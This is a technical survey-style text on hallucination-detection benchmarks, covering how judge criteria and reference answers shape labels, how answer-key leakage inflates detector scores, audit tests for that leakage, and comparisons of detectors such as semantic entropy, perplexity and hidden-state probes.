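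A judge's labels depend on which criterion it is told to apply. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. An answer is faithful to the reference if the reference supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if it doesn't contradict the reference and contains no specific false detail, such as a wrong date.

| Model's answer | Faithful to the reference? | Factually correct? |
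|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Yes | Yes |
| "Lyon" | No | No |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | No | No |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | No | Yes |

The two criteria disagree only on the last answer, which adds a true detail that the reference leaves out. Chat models frequently add such details, and reference answers are often a few words long. Faithfulness is a sensible criterion if the model has to answer from supplied documents, but a reference answer in a trivia dataset isn't meant to contain everything true about the subject.

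To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers that three open models gave to 300 questions. One person labelled them all for factual correctness, using web searches where the reference wasn't enough, and found 401 hallucinated and 499 correct. A second person labelled 300 of them independently. The researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

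The two people agreed on 90.3% of the answers (κ = 0.81). The table shows each automatic labeller's mistakes, measured against the first person's labels.

| Labeller | Correct answers marked hallucinated (of 499) | Hallucinated answers marked correct (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
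| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 26 | 260 |

BERTScore compares texts by their representations in a language model instead of by their exact words. The entailment model checks whether the reference logically supports the whole answer, so it rejected nearly every correct answer that contained information not in the reference.

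Here ROUGE-L accepts many wrong answers, the opposite of the mistake Janiak and colleagues found. This happens because of the cut-off, which Valjakka and colleagues tuned on human labels for other answers in the set. The best values were between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. A cut-off that low accepts long correct answers, but also wrong ones that happen to share a word with the reference. No cut-off avoided both mistakes, and κ was at most 0.48 even when the cut-off was tuned on the test answers themselves.

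Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge must flag any claim that the reference doesn't support and ignore outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 applied this literally and rejected 381 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same prompt, rejected only 84, so a benchmark's labels can depend heavily on how the judge interprets an instruction.

The factual prompt uses a different criterion, but it is also longer and includes a decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts to separate these effects and tested all four on GPT-5 mini.

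| Criterion | κ with a short prompt | κ with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the reference | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factually correct | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised κ by at least 0.3 in either format. Adding the decision tree made little difference to the factual prompt and made the faithfulness prompt worse.

Another experiment tested whether extra details cause the false alarms. The researchers took 138 answers that both people had judged correct and deleted everything except the core answer. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini marked 73 of the originals as hallucinated but only 32 of the shortened versions, so extra details account for more than half of these false alarms.

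### The limits of model judges

Answer length remains a problem even with a better prompt. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Long answers are harder for people too, but agreement between the two people fell much less on the longest answers than the judges' agreement with the human labels did. Length can therefore still influence both the labels and a detector, although less than it does with ROUGE.

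A judge may also look more reliable on a validation set than it is in use. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5 mini against the human labels of TruthfulQA's own answers and found 95.3% agreement (κ of about 0.91). The judge missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers but rejected 83 of 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge model-written answers to questions from the same dataset, and κ was between 0.48 and 0.66, even with the factual prompt. Those answers were often long, and many were cut off at the length limit. The two people also agreed less on this dataset, with a κ of 0.69.

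Many detectors are language models, so they can also share mistakes with labels that come from a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that such labels make these detectors appear better than they are. Randomly flipping labels made detectors look worse, as the formula for unrelated errors predicts. The risk of shared mistakes is probably greatest when the same model supplies the labels and acts as the detector, because it may accept the same false claim both times.

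Researchers also disagree about how to label a refusal. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, whereas *CHORD* (2026), which describes a new detector, groups it with correct answers. The choice can affect many labels. Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, when Janiak and colleagues included examples in the prompt but left out the passages. A detector that gives refusals high scores would do well under one rule and badly under the other.

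ROUGE has practical advantages over a judge. It takes almost no compute and gives the same label every time, while a company can change or withdraw a model used as a judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, defend a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5 for short answers, comparing it to marking an exam by looking for key words. Their examples suit the rule. For instance, "Yuri Gagarin" scores 0.67 against the reference "gagarin", so it counts as correct. They recommend more robust labels for long answers.

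Even with short answers, the labels need to be accurate enough for the comparison a study makes. Wang, Wei and colleagues' detector beats Eigenscore by an average of only 0.002 to 0.006 on each of three models. Switching from ROUGE to a judge changed some AUROCs in *The Illusion of Progress* by more than 0.1. The effect should be much smaller on short answers, but different labels could still erase a lead of a few thousandths.

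## How common the dependence is, and how to test for it

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability or hallucination-detection papers report scores that require the correct answer. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, survey hallucination benchmarks and detectors, sorting benchmarks by how the errors arise and detectors by the model access they need, but they don't record which results depend on reference answers. Existing counts cover related questions about papers, datasets or types of method.

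### Existing counts

The largest count, by Kapoor and Narayanan, covers scientific papers that use machine learning. It draws on reviews in which researchers looked for leakage in their own field. An early version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), included 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 329 affected papers. The version published in 2023 gives 294 affected papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's online list of the same name had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Among the reviews that report how many papers they checked, the affected share ranges from 15% in one on neuroimaging to 100% in two that covered fewer than 20 papers each.

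These figures show how easily leakage gets into published work, but they don't estimate its rate among hallucination detectors. Kapoor and Narayanan leave out research on machine-learning methods, which includes most work on detectors. Most of the reviews also report other mistakes, such as testing a model on its training data. The nearest equivalent to an oracle-dependent score is an "illegitimate feature", an input the model should not have, such as a proxy for the outcome. Only 7 of the 41 reviews mention one.

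The total of about 650 papers is probably too low even for the fields it covers, because most reviews check what papers say and not their code. A later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, calls it a "vast underestimate". Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 studies that predict civil wars and found leakage in four, including one whose inputs contained proxies for the outcome. None of these errors was visible in the papers, so a census of hallucination detectors would also have to examine code.

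Namjoo and colleagues counted datasets instead, applying their six surface features to 14 benchmarks. For at least eight, the wording of the answers predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.578 or more, while PIQA, a test of common sense, was close to chance at 0.509. Many of the 14 test logical inference or common sense rather than hallucination. The count also shows only how many benchmarks reveal their labels through wording, and a detector may not exploit this.

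| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Scientific papers with any kind of leakage | 648 |
| Namjoo and colleagues | Benchmarks whose wording predicts the label | At least 8 of 14 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Hallucination datasets that they classify as teacher-forced | 4 of 6 |
| Pesaranghader and Li | Types of detection method that require ground truth | 1 of 5, and 1 in part |

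### Why a table of methods misses the dependence

Pesaranghader and Li describe internal state monitoring as reading a model's hidden layers, attention weights and logits. They list it in a table as requiring no ground truth, but each of these readings has one version that works on a live question and another that doesn't.

| What the detector reads | Usable on a live question | Needs ground truth |
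|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Activations at the last token of the response | Activations at a token found by searching for the reference answer |
| Attention weights | Attention to all retrieved text | Attention to the gold passage |
| Logits | Rank of the token the model wrote | Rank of the correct token |

Belikova and Rykov's table of detectors lists the probe of Orgad and colleagues as an example of a hidden-state probe. It gives the access the probe needs, the unit of text it scores, and whether it can run on a substitute model. These columns don't show that Orgad and colleagues located many of the tokens by searching for the reference answer.

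*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same tasks, lists the information each detector requires. Perplexity, for example, needs token probabilities. This is more useful than a list of method types, but short entries can still mislead. The entry for self-evaluation, "True-token probability", means the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, but a reader might take it to mean the probability of the correct answer. The list also describes *OpenHalDet*'s own implementations, and the code behind an AUROC published elsewhere may differ.

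A table of methods can't show whether the answer key affected the input text or the settings, because both depend on the experiment. The same probe's AUROC can be inflated on one benchmark but not on another.

### How to audit a score

Someone with access to a detector's code and data can check for all five routes:

1. List every input of the score, including whatever the code uses to choose tokens, build prompts and drop responses. For each input, note whether it would exist before anyone knew the correct answer.
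2. Replace each stored reference answer and evidence mark with one from another question. Keep the responses and correctness labels fixed, recompute the scores and look for changes.
3. Hide parts of the input, for example by giving the model the answer without the question.
4. Train a simple classifier on the text alone and compare its AUROC with the detector's.
5. Repeat the test on answers that the model writes itself.
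6. Fix the layer, cut-off and other settings before looking at the test labels.

The table shows which routes each step can expose or close. It also includes two versions of a common test that shuffles the correctness labels.

| Test | Target | Position | Input text | Evidence | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt stored answers and evidence marks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
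| Hide parts of the input | No | No | Often | No | No |
| Text-only baseline | No | Sometimes | Often | No | No |
| Live generation | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Settings fixed in advance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shuffle labels after scoring | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shuffle labels and repeat everything | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Listing the inputs covers every route, but only if the list is complete. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) shows how to make such a list precise. The study tests detectors that look for imports of nonexistent packages in AI-written code. It writes out the rule that sets the label, which checks whether the package's name or an alias is in a saved copy of the package registry, and separately writes out each detector's rule. One detector uses the same rule as the label, so it is always right by construction,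 and the study treats it as an upper limit rather than a competitor.

Developers can check a package registry at any time, so this detector is still deployable. Its perfect score is not evidence of its quality, but the registry check is useful. Auditors therefore have to determine both whether an input overlaps with the label and whether users would have that input.

Corrupting the stored answers catches dependence that a list might miss. Suppose an auditor changes the stored answer to the earlier question about Connecticut from "Hartford" to "Lima". The procedure of Orgad and colleagues would no longer find the stored answer in "It is Hartford, Connecticut", so it would use a language model to extract the answer. If the model marked "Hartford, Connecticut", the probe would read "Connecticut" instead of "Hartford", and its score would probably change. Most wrong responses would keep their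 scores because they never contained the stored answer, so the auditor should check the largest change as well as the average. The auditor also has to recompute the features, since features loaded from a saved file would stay the same even if the code that produces them depends on the stored answers.

This test can't expose a benchmark whose scored text is the reference answer. In a HaluEval item, for example, the model's input might include "Conservative", copied from the answer key. If the auditor corrupts the key after the program has built the input, the score stays the same and the benchmark passes. If the auditor corrupts the key before the input is built, the model receives a different answer, and even a sound detector's score may change.

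Hiding the question and the documents is a better test for this problem. Magata and Shimomura did this and found that probes did nearly as well on the answer alone. A text-only baseline takes less work, but a method that relies on a leak can still beat it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu accept an AUROC above 0.85 as valid if its confidence interval stays above 0.80 and it beats their text control by more than 0.05. One of their methods, which compares an answer's activations with the average difference between correct and false answers, meets both conditions on MedHallu. It scored 1.00, which is 0.29 above the text control. They still call the result an artifact because of how the benchmark produced its answers. Their table of checks reverses the sign of the difference, giving it as −0.291.

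A text-only baseline can sometimes expose leakage through the token's position too, if the classifier sees only the words at the chosen position.

Live generation removes prewritten answers but doesn't fix most of the other problems. For example, the logit difference that duplicates the correctness label would still have an AUROC of 1.

Fixing the settings in advance should include deciding whether a high score means a right or wrong answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their probes' settings before opening the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench, and used the same relative layer depths in all 12 models. Another of their methods had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They note that reversing the scores would give 0.73, but they keep 0.27 in the main table. This is the right choice because they needed the labels to discover that the scores were backwards.

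### Why shuffled labels prove little

Many studies randomly reassign the correctness labels and check that AUROC falls to about 0.5. A score computed from the reference answer passes this test as easily as any other score, because it is unrelated to the new labels.

In the earlier example of leakage, the four scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 gave an AUROC of 1. The six ways to label two of these four answers as hallucinated give AUROCs of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.5. The scores before the leak give the same average.

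Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results show this on real data. They shuffled the test labels 30 times for each AUROC above 0.85.

| Method and dataset | AUROC | Average with shuffled labels | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with average difference, HaluEval | 1.000 | 0.500 | Artifact |
| Comparison with average difference, MedHallu | 1.000 | 0.497 | Artifact |
| DRIFT, HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.500 | Valid |

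A stricter version shuffles all the labels at the start, then repeats the training, the choice of layer and the test. It can expose settings chosen with test labels, because picking the layer with the best test score gives an average AUROC above 0.5 even when every layer is useless. It can also expose overlap between the training and test data, because a classifier can memorize the shuffled labels of the shared examples. It doesn't detect features computed from the reference answer.

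### A worked audit

*The Detectability Gap*, a September 2026 study, applied several of these tests to its own detector, using four language models and three sets of factual questions. Two of the models are diffusion language models, which begin with masked text and fill it in over many steps. The detector computes 36 features at 31 checkpoints during this process, so it can give a warning before the answer is finished.

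| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrupt the stored answers | No feature changed |
| Replace all steps after a checkpoint with noise | No feature changed at any of the 31 checkpoints |
| Shuffle the labels | AUROC fell to chance |
| Replace the features with random numbers | AUROC stayed within 0.06 of chance |
| Look for duplicates | Passed |

The unchanged features are good evidence that the detector doesn't read the stored answers. The noise test shows that the early warnings don't use later steps, which a live system wouldn't have yet. The check with random numbers is weaker, since a deviation of up to 0.06 could hide a small fault in the procedure.

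The study's design rules out some other problems, because the models write their own answers and one rule extracts the short answer from every response without using the reference. The detector catches between 66% and 88% of hallucinations at a cut-off that limits false alarms to 30%, but none of the audit's checks covers how this cut-off was chosen. The detector's average AUROC was 0.793 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.748 when it was trained on two datasets and tested on the third. Ten of the 36 features describe the question, and a question-only test would show how much they contribute.

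The study also checked whether strict matching with the reference answers had produced wrong labels. It used two language models to reassess 1,214 prompts on which a model had repeatedly given the same answer and been marked wrong. Only six of those answers turned out to be correct, and relabelling them changed the affected results by less than 0.005.

A score can be circular even if it doesn't use the reference answer. *The Detectability Gap* samples three answers to each question, separates errors that the model repeats from errors that vary, and tests a detector that measures how much the three answers disagree. The detector's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for the varied errors but only 0.34 to 0.55 for the repeated ones. Much of this difference follows from the definitions, because the detector's score had a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00 with the measure used to sort the errors. Corrupting the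 stored reference answers would not reveal this circularity, because the detector's score doesn't use them.

The study therefore kept the two groups fixed and tried other scores. The difference in AUROC, originally 0.35 to 0.46, fell to between 0.13 and 0.29 with a score based on the words in the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 with one based on their meaning. In a stricter test on one model, with only 50 questions per dataset, the study sorted the errors using nine answers per question and computed the scores from another nine. The difference remained clear on two datasets but nearly disappeared on PopQA, where it was 0.065 with the word-based score and 0.019 with the meaning-based score.

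### Testing whether a model uses a cue

A benchmark can contain a revealing cue that a detector ignores. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) addresses this with four tests that require no new labels. The tests are for benchmarks in which a language model, called the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and tries to identify which step or agent caused the failure.

| Test | Procedure |
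|---|---|
| Input restriction | See whether a small part of the log is enough to predict the label |
| Cue following | Move or reword the cue, leave the error in place and see how the judge's answers change |
| Residual accuracy | Grade the judge on the runs that a simple predictor gets wrong |
| Aggregation | Recalculate the results with a different mix of failures or a different metric |

Who&When Pro, the successor to the Who&When benchmark, creates failures by adding an instruction that makes an agent go wrong at one step. Xu and Gao studied 311 runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in every run. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole log, found it in 58.8%. The tests can't show whether the classifier recognized traces of the added instruction or whether the mistakes were stated plainly in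 the text of the faulty steps.

The logs contain another cue, which is clearly an artifact. The agent's steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so always choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. To test whether judges rely on this, Xu and Gao added reasoning about the task to the steps that lacked it. They tested ordinary judges and small models that they had trained on the benchmark's labels, training each small model twice.

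| Judge | Original accuracy | Change with added reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | −97.7 and −99.0 |

The trained judges had learned to use the point where the reasoning stops as a cue, and their near-perfect accuracy depended on it. However, at most 8.4% of their answers changed to the new last step with reasoning. Most of the answers that became wrong named other steps after the error, so a researcher who counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed the dependence. Researchers could test hallucination detectors similarly, for example by rewriting HaluEval's correct answer "Conservative" as a full sentence and checking whether the detector starts to flag it.

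Two methods with the same overall accuracy can also find very different sets of errors. AFTraj, another benchmark, combines errors that researchers injected with errors that agents made on their own. On its 163 failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of the errors, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%.

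| Failures | Found by GPT-4.1 | Found by the one-turn classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected errors | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| 55 natural errors | 54.5% | 20.0% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The tie depends on the mix of natural and injected errors. If half the errors were natural, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51.3% to 42.9%. Task type may explain some of the difference, because all of AFTraj's coding failures are injected.

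The choice of metric can also create a tie. In Aegis, a third benchmark, the task is to name all the agents at fault in a conversation. A rule that blames every agent scores 49.2% on a version of F1 that gives partial credit, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When only an exactly correct set of agents counts, the rule scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

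## Detectors that work without the answer, and how well they do

A company can run the following kinds of detector on a live question. It can also run three methods described earlier, which are attributions of the written token, passage removal and entailment checks.

| Kind of detector | What it reads | Extra work per answer | Trained on labelled answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | Five to ten more answers, and comparisons between them | No |
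| Token probabilities | The probability of each written token | Almost none | No |
| Logit lens entropy | The spread of candidate tokens at every layer | Three lens readings per layer | Yes |
| Attention statistics | Where each token of the answer attends | A slightly slower pass through the model | Usually |
| Hidden-state probes | Activations | Almost none | Yes |

All of them need some labelled answers to set a cut-off.

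### Agreement among sampled answers

A model that knows an answer tends to repeat it when someone asks again, while a model that is guessing tends to vary. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures this variation. The detector asks the same question several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. An entailment model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is

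SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If the model's token probabilities are available, the detector can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers.

Suppose that a model answers the Scottish question ten times:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert the Bruce | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| William Wallace | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
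| Andrew Moray | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.94. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. "Sir William Wallace" and "It was William Wallace" count as one meaning, so rewording an answer doesn't raise the score.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score, mean pairwise distance. An entailment model rates every pair of answers from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the average rating. If the model rates pairs with the same meaning 1 and all other pairs 0, the example scores 1 − (25 + 16 + 1)/100 = 0.58.

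Xue and colleagues also estimated how well any method could do with these ratings by training a neural network to predict correctness from the full grid of ratings. They treated the network's performance as an approximate ceiling. On two datasets and three models, the best existing score came close to that ceiling, so a better formula for the same ten answers is unlikely to help much.

Most of the extra computation goes into generating ten extra answers, and the full grid also takes 100 entailment ratings. The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats. If all ten answers are "Robert the Bruce", the entropy is 0 and the method doesn't flag the wrong answer. This is why the detector in *The Detectability Gap* did so poorly on repeated errors.

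The score also depends more on the question than on the answer the user sees. In the example, it is 0.94 whether that answer is "Robert the Bruce" or "William Wallace".

### Token probabilities and logit lens entropy

Perplexity needs only the answer that the user sees. For an answer of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token in its answer a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.27. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer, so the score takes little extra computation. But a token's probability may be low only because the answer can be worded in several ways. For example, a model that strongly favors one name may still split its probability between starting with "William" and starting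 with "It was". Perplexity also misses wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability.

*TriLens* measures uncertainty before the last layer. At each layer, it applies the logit lens separately to the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block and the running vector that combines them, then computes the entropy of each resulting set of probabilities. This gives 3L numbers for a model with L layers, or 84 for Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network learns from labelled answers which patterns accompany errors. The three readings are kept separate because attention is thought to mostly carry information from the prompt, while the feed-forward blocks supply what the model learned in training. If their outputs favor different tokens, the entropy may stay high for longer.

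The table shows the range of AUROCs over four question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.53–0.75 | 0.53–0.70 | 0.59–0.71 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.83 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.70–0.78 |
| ICR Probe | 0.80–0.84 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.74–0.79 |
| TriLens | 0.91–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.89–0.94 |

TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Adding either module's entropy to that of the running vector helped every time, and using all three entropies helped further.

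These results probably overstate how well *TriLens* would perform on live questions. On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, it takes its positive and negative examples from the datasets, and in HaluEval the length of an answer predicts its label. The entropies could reflect differences in wording as well as uncertainty about facts. A test on answers that the models write themselves would show how much of the lead remains.

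### Attention statistics

Some detectors summarize where the tokens of an answer attend. One common statistic is prompt mass, the share of a token's attention that falls on the prompt. Others are the entropy of the attention weights, the largest weight, and the weight on the previous token. A low prompt mass may mean the model is continuing its own text instead of using the supplied documents.

Until recently, computing these statistics for long texts took a lot of memory. Standard software first stores the weight between every pair of tokens, which for one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. Fast attention software avoids storing the weights by processing them in small blocks. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) adds up the statistics while each block is in memory. Prompt mass requires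 one extra running total per token. A few statistics, such as the total attention a token receives from all later tokens, require a second pass over the blocks.

Collecting the statistics used by five published detectors slowed a pass through Qwen3-8B by 16% at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. On one long example, the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory, while the standard method added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB.

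A detector can use attention from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. Volodichev and colleagues gave the documents, question and finished answer to small Qwen3 models, called proxies, and trained classifiers on the proxies' internals. This makes white-box detection possible even for answers from a closed model. The detector also processes prewritten text both in the test and in deployment, so testing on prewritten text is not in itself leakage.

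The 4-billion-parameter proxy had a higher F1 than the best of nine language-model judges on two of three benchmarks. Most of its ability came from hidden states. Attention statistics alone did clearly worse than hidden states alone on HaluBench and TRIVIA+, but about as well on RAGTruth. Adding attention statistics to the other features significantly raised F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and proxy and never significantly lowered it.

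Volodichev and colleagues filtered HaluBench first, because a simple word-based classifier that saw only the answers had reached an AUROC of 0.84. The filtering removes some of the leakage described earlier, but attention still can't show whether an answer relied on the right passage.

### Probes trained on earlier answers

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a small classifier on a model's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell first trained it on simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals, companies and chemical elements. Once trained, the classifier scores a new answer in almost no time.

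Training on old labels is legitimate because they describe other answers, but it helps with a new answer only if the relationship between activations and errors stays the same:

P(hallucinated | activations) on new questions = P(hallucinated | activations) on the training questions

A new subject, a different prompt format, an updated model or even a small change in wording can break this equality. Dubanowska and colleagues recount that earlier researchers reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance by negating the test sentences, which suggests that the detector had partly learned something other than truth.

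Dubanowska and colleagues, who work at Samsung, trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. All used Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Using one didn't help the detector generalize to new data.

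The fall is overstated because detectors can score higher on RAGTruth by recognising the type of task. On its question-answering part alone, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.690. A version trained on those questions still dropped to 0.509 on SQuAD, which also consists of questions about supplied text.

The cut-off failed too. When SAPLMA was trained on all of RAGTruth, it flagged every SQuAD answer, so it caught all the hallucinations but only 26% of its flags were right. When it was trained on just the question-answering part of RAGTruth, it caught 0.5% of the hallucinations. A company would have noticed within a day that the first version flagged everything, but might never have noticed how much the second version missed.

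Transfer doesn't always fail so badly. In *The Detectability Gap*, the detector's average AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on a new dataset, perhaps because all the datasets asked factual questions and the detector was trained on two of them at once. It is safest to label some answers from the new setting before relying on an old probe there.

### Sixteen methods under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every method. It sorts the methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states or attention.

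The next table averages the benchmark's main results over four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). The first three columns of figures are averages over all methods with a given type of access, and the last three each show results for a single method.

| Scenario | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
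| Answers from retrieved text | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Agents' use of tools | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

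The averages for the three levels of access are very close. Access to hidden states helps only if a method uses them well. On question answering, two white-box methods, ICR Probe and CCS, averaged 0.60 and 0.57, far below SAPLMA. ICR Probe had scored 0.74 to 0.84 in the tests in *TriLens*, so beating it there may be less impressive than it appears.

SAPLMA's lead depends on having labelled training data. *OpenHalDet* makes 60% of each dataset available for training and 20% for testing, so SAPLMA can learn from questions very similar to those in its test. A company with a few thousand labelled answers from its own service could hope for similar results. A company without such labels would be better off considering perplexity, which averaged 0.70 on question answering without any training. MIND, another strong white-box method, averaged 0.77 and trains on hidden states in a framework that its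 paper calls unsupervised.

Semantic entropy did worse in *OpenHalDet* than in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it was the best detector on one dataset under a judge's labels. One reason may be that *OpenHalDet* samples five answers instead of ten. Five answers can be divided into groups by size in only seven ways, so scores based on counting the answers in each group often tie. The grouping step may also have hurt performance. On mathematics, semantic entropy averaged 0.56, but a method that only compares the wording of the same five answers averaged 0.74. The samples evidently contained useful information that the grouping lost, perhaps because entailment models work poorly on long worked solutions.

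The five routes give a way to check the protocol:

| Route | What the benchmark does | Remaining concern |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Scores use the tokens the model wrote | None apparent |
| Position | Hidden-state methods average over all tokens of the answer by default | None apparent |
| Input text | Each model writes its own answers | Reference answers sit in the same record as the prompt, so a coding error could mix them |
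| Evidence | Methods receive the supplied text without marks on the relevant part | None apparent |
| Settings | A separate 20% of each dataset is available for validation | No AUROC is below 0.50 |

The last concern is the most serious. The main table has more than 500 AUROCs, and dozens lie between 0.50 and 0.55. If the direction of every score had been fixed beforehand, some of the weakest methods should have landed slightly below 0.50 by chance. None did, which suggests that someone reversed scores after seeing the test labels. This would inflate the AUROCs of the weakest methods most and hardly affect SAPLMA's.

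GPT-4o mini labels the answers using the references, and the benchmark excludes refusals. The results contain a likely copying error, since the AUROCs of perplexity and length-normalized entropy for Qwen3-8B, given as percentages, are identical to two decimal places in four scenarios.

### From AUROC to useful warnings

An AUROC compares one hallucinated answer with one correct answer, but in most services correct answers are far more common. Suppose that 5% of answers are hallucinated, and that a detector catches 80% of them while raising false alarms on 10% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

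- 50 are hallucinated, and the detector flags 40 of them.
- 950 are correct, and the detector flags 95 of them.

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. In general,

share of flags that are right = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the share of answers that are hallucinated, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With the same detector, the result rises to 67% if one answer in five is hallucinated and falls to 7% if one in a hundred is. For 90% of the flags to be right at the original 5%, the detector would have to keep false alarms below about 0.5% while still catching 80%.

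The flags can still be useful. Only 10 of the 865 answers that pass are hallucinated, an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% before filtering.

A detector that catches 80% with 10% false alarms is also better than most of those in *OpenHalDet*. If the scores of correct and hallucinated answers follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC translates into warnings as follows:

| AUROC | Hallucinations caught at 10% false alarms | Flags that are right if 5% of answers are hallucinated |
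|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.78 (SAPLMA on question answering) | 42% | 18% |
| 0.70 (perplexity on question answering) | 29% | 13% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10% | 5% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but the table shows roughly what a decent AUROC means for the person reading the warnings.

### Setting the cut-off

To choose a cut-off, a company can label a random sample of its own recent answers. It then runs the detector on the sample and picks the score that only 10% of the correct answers exceed.

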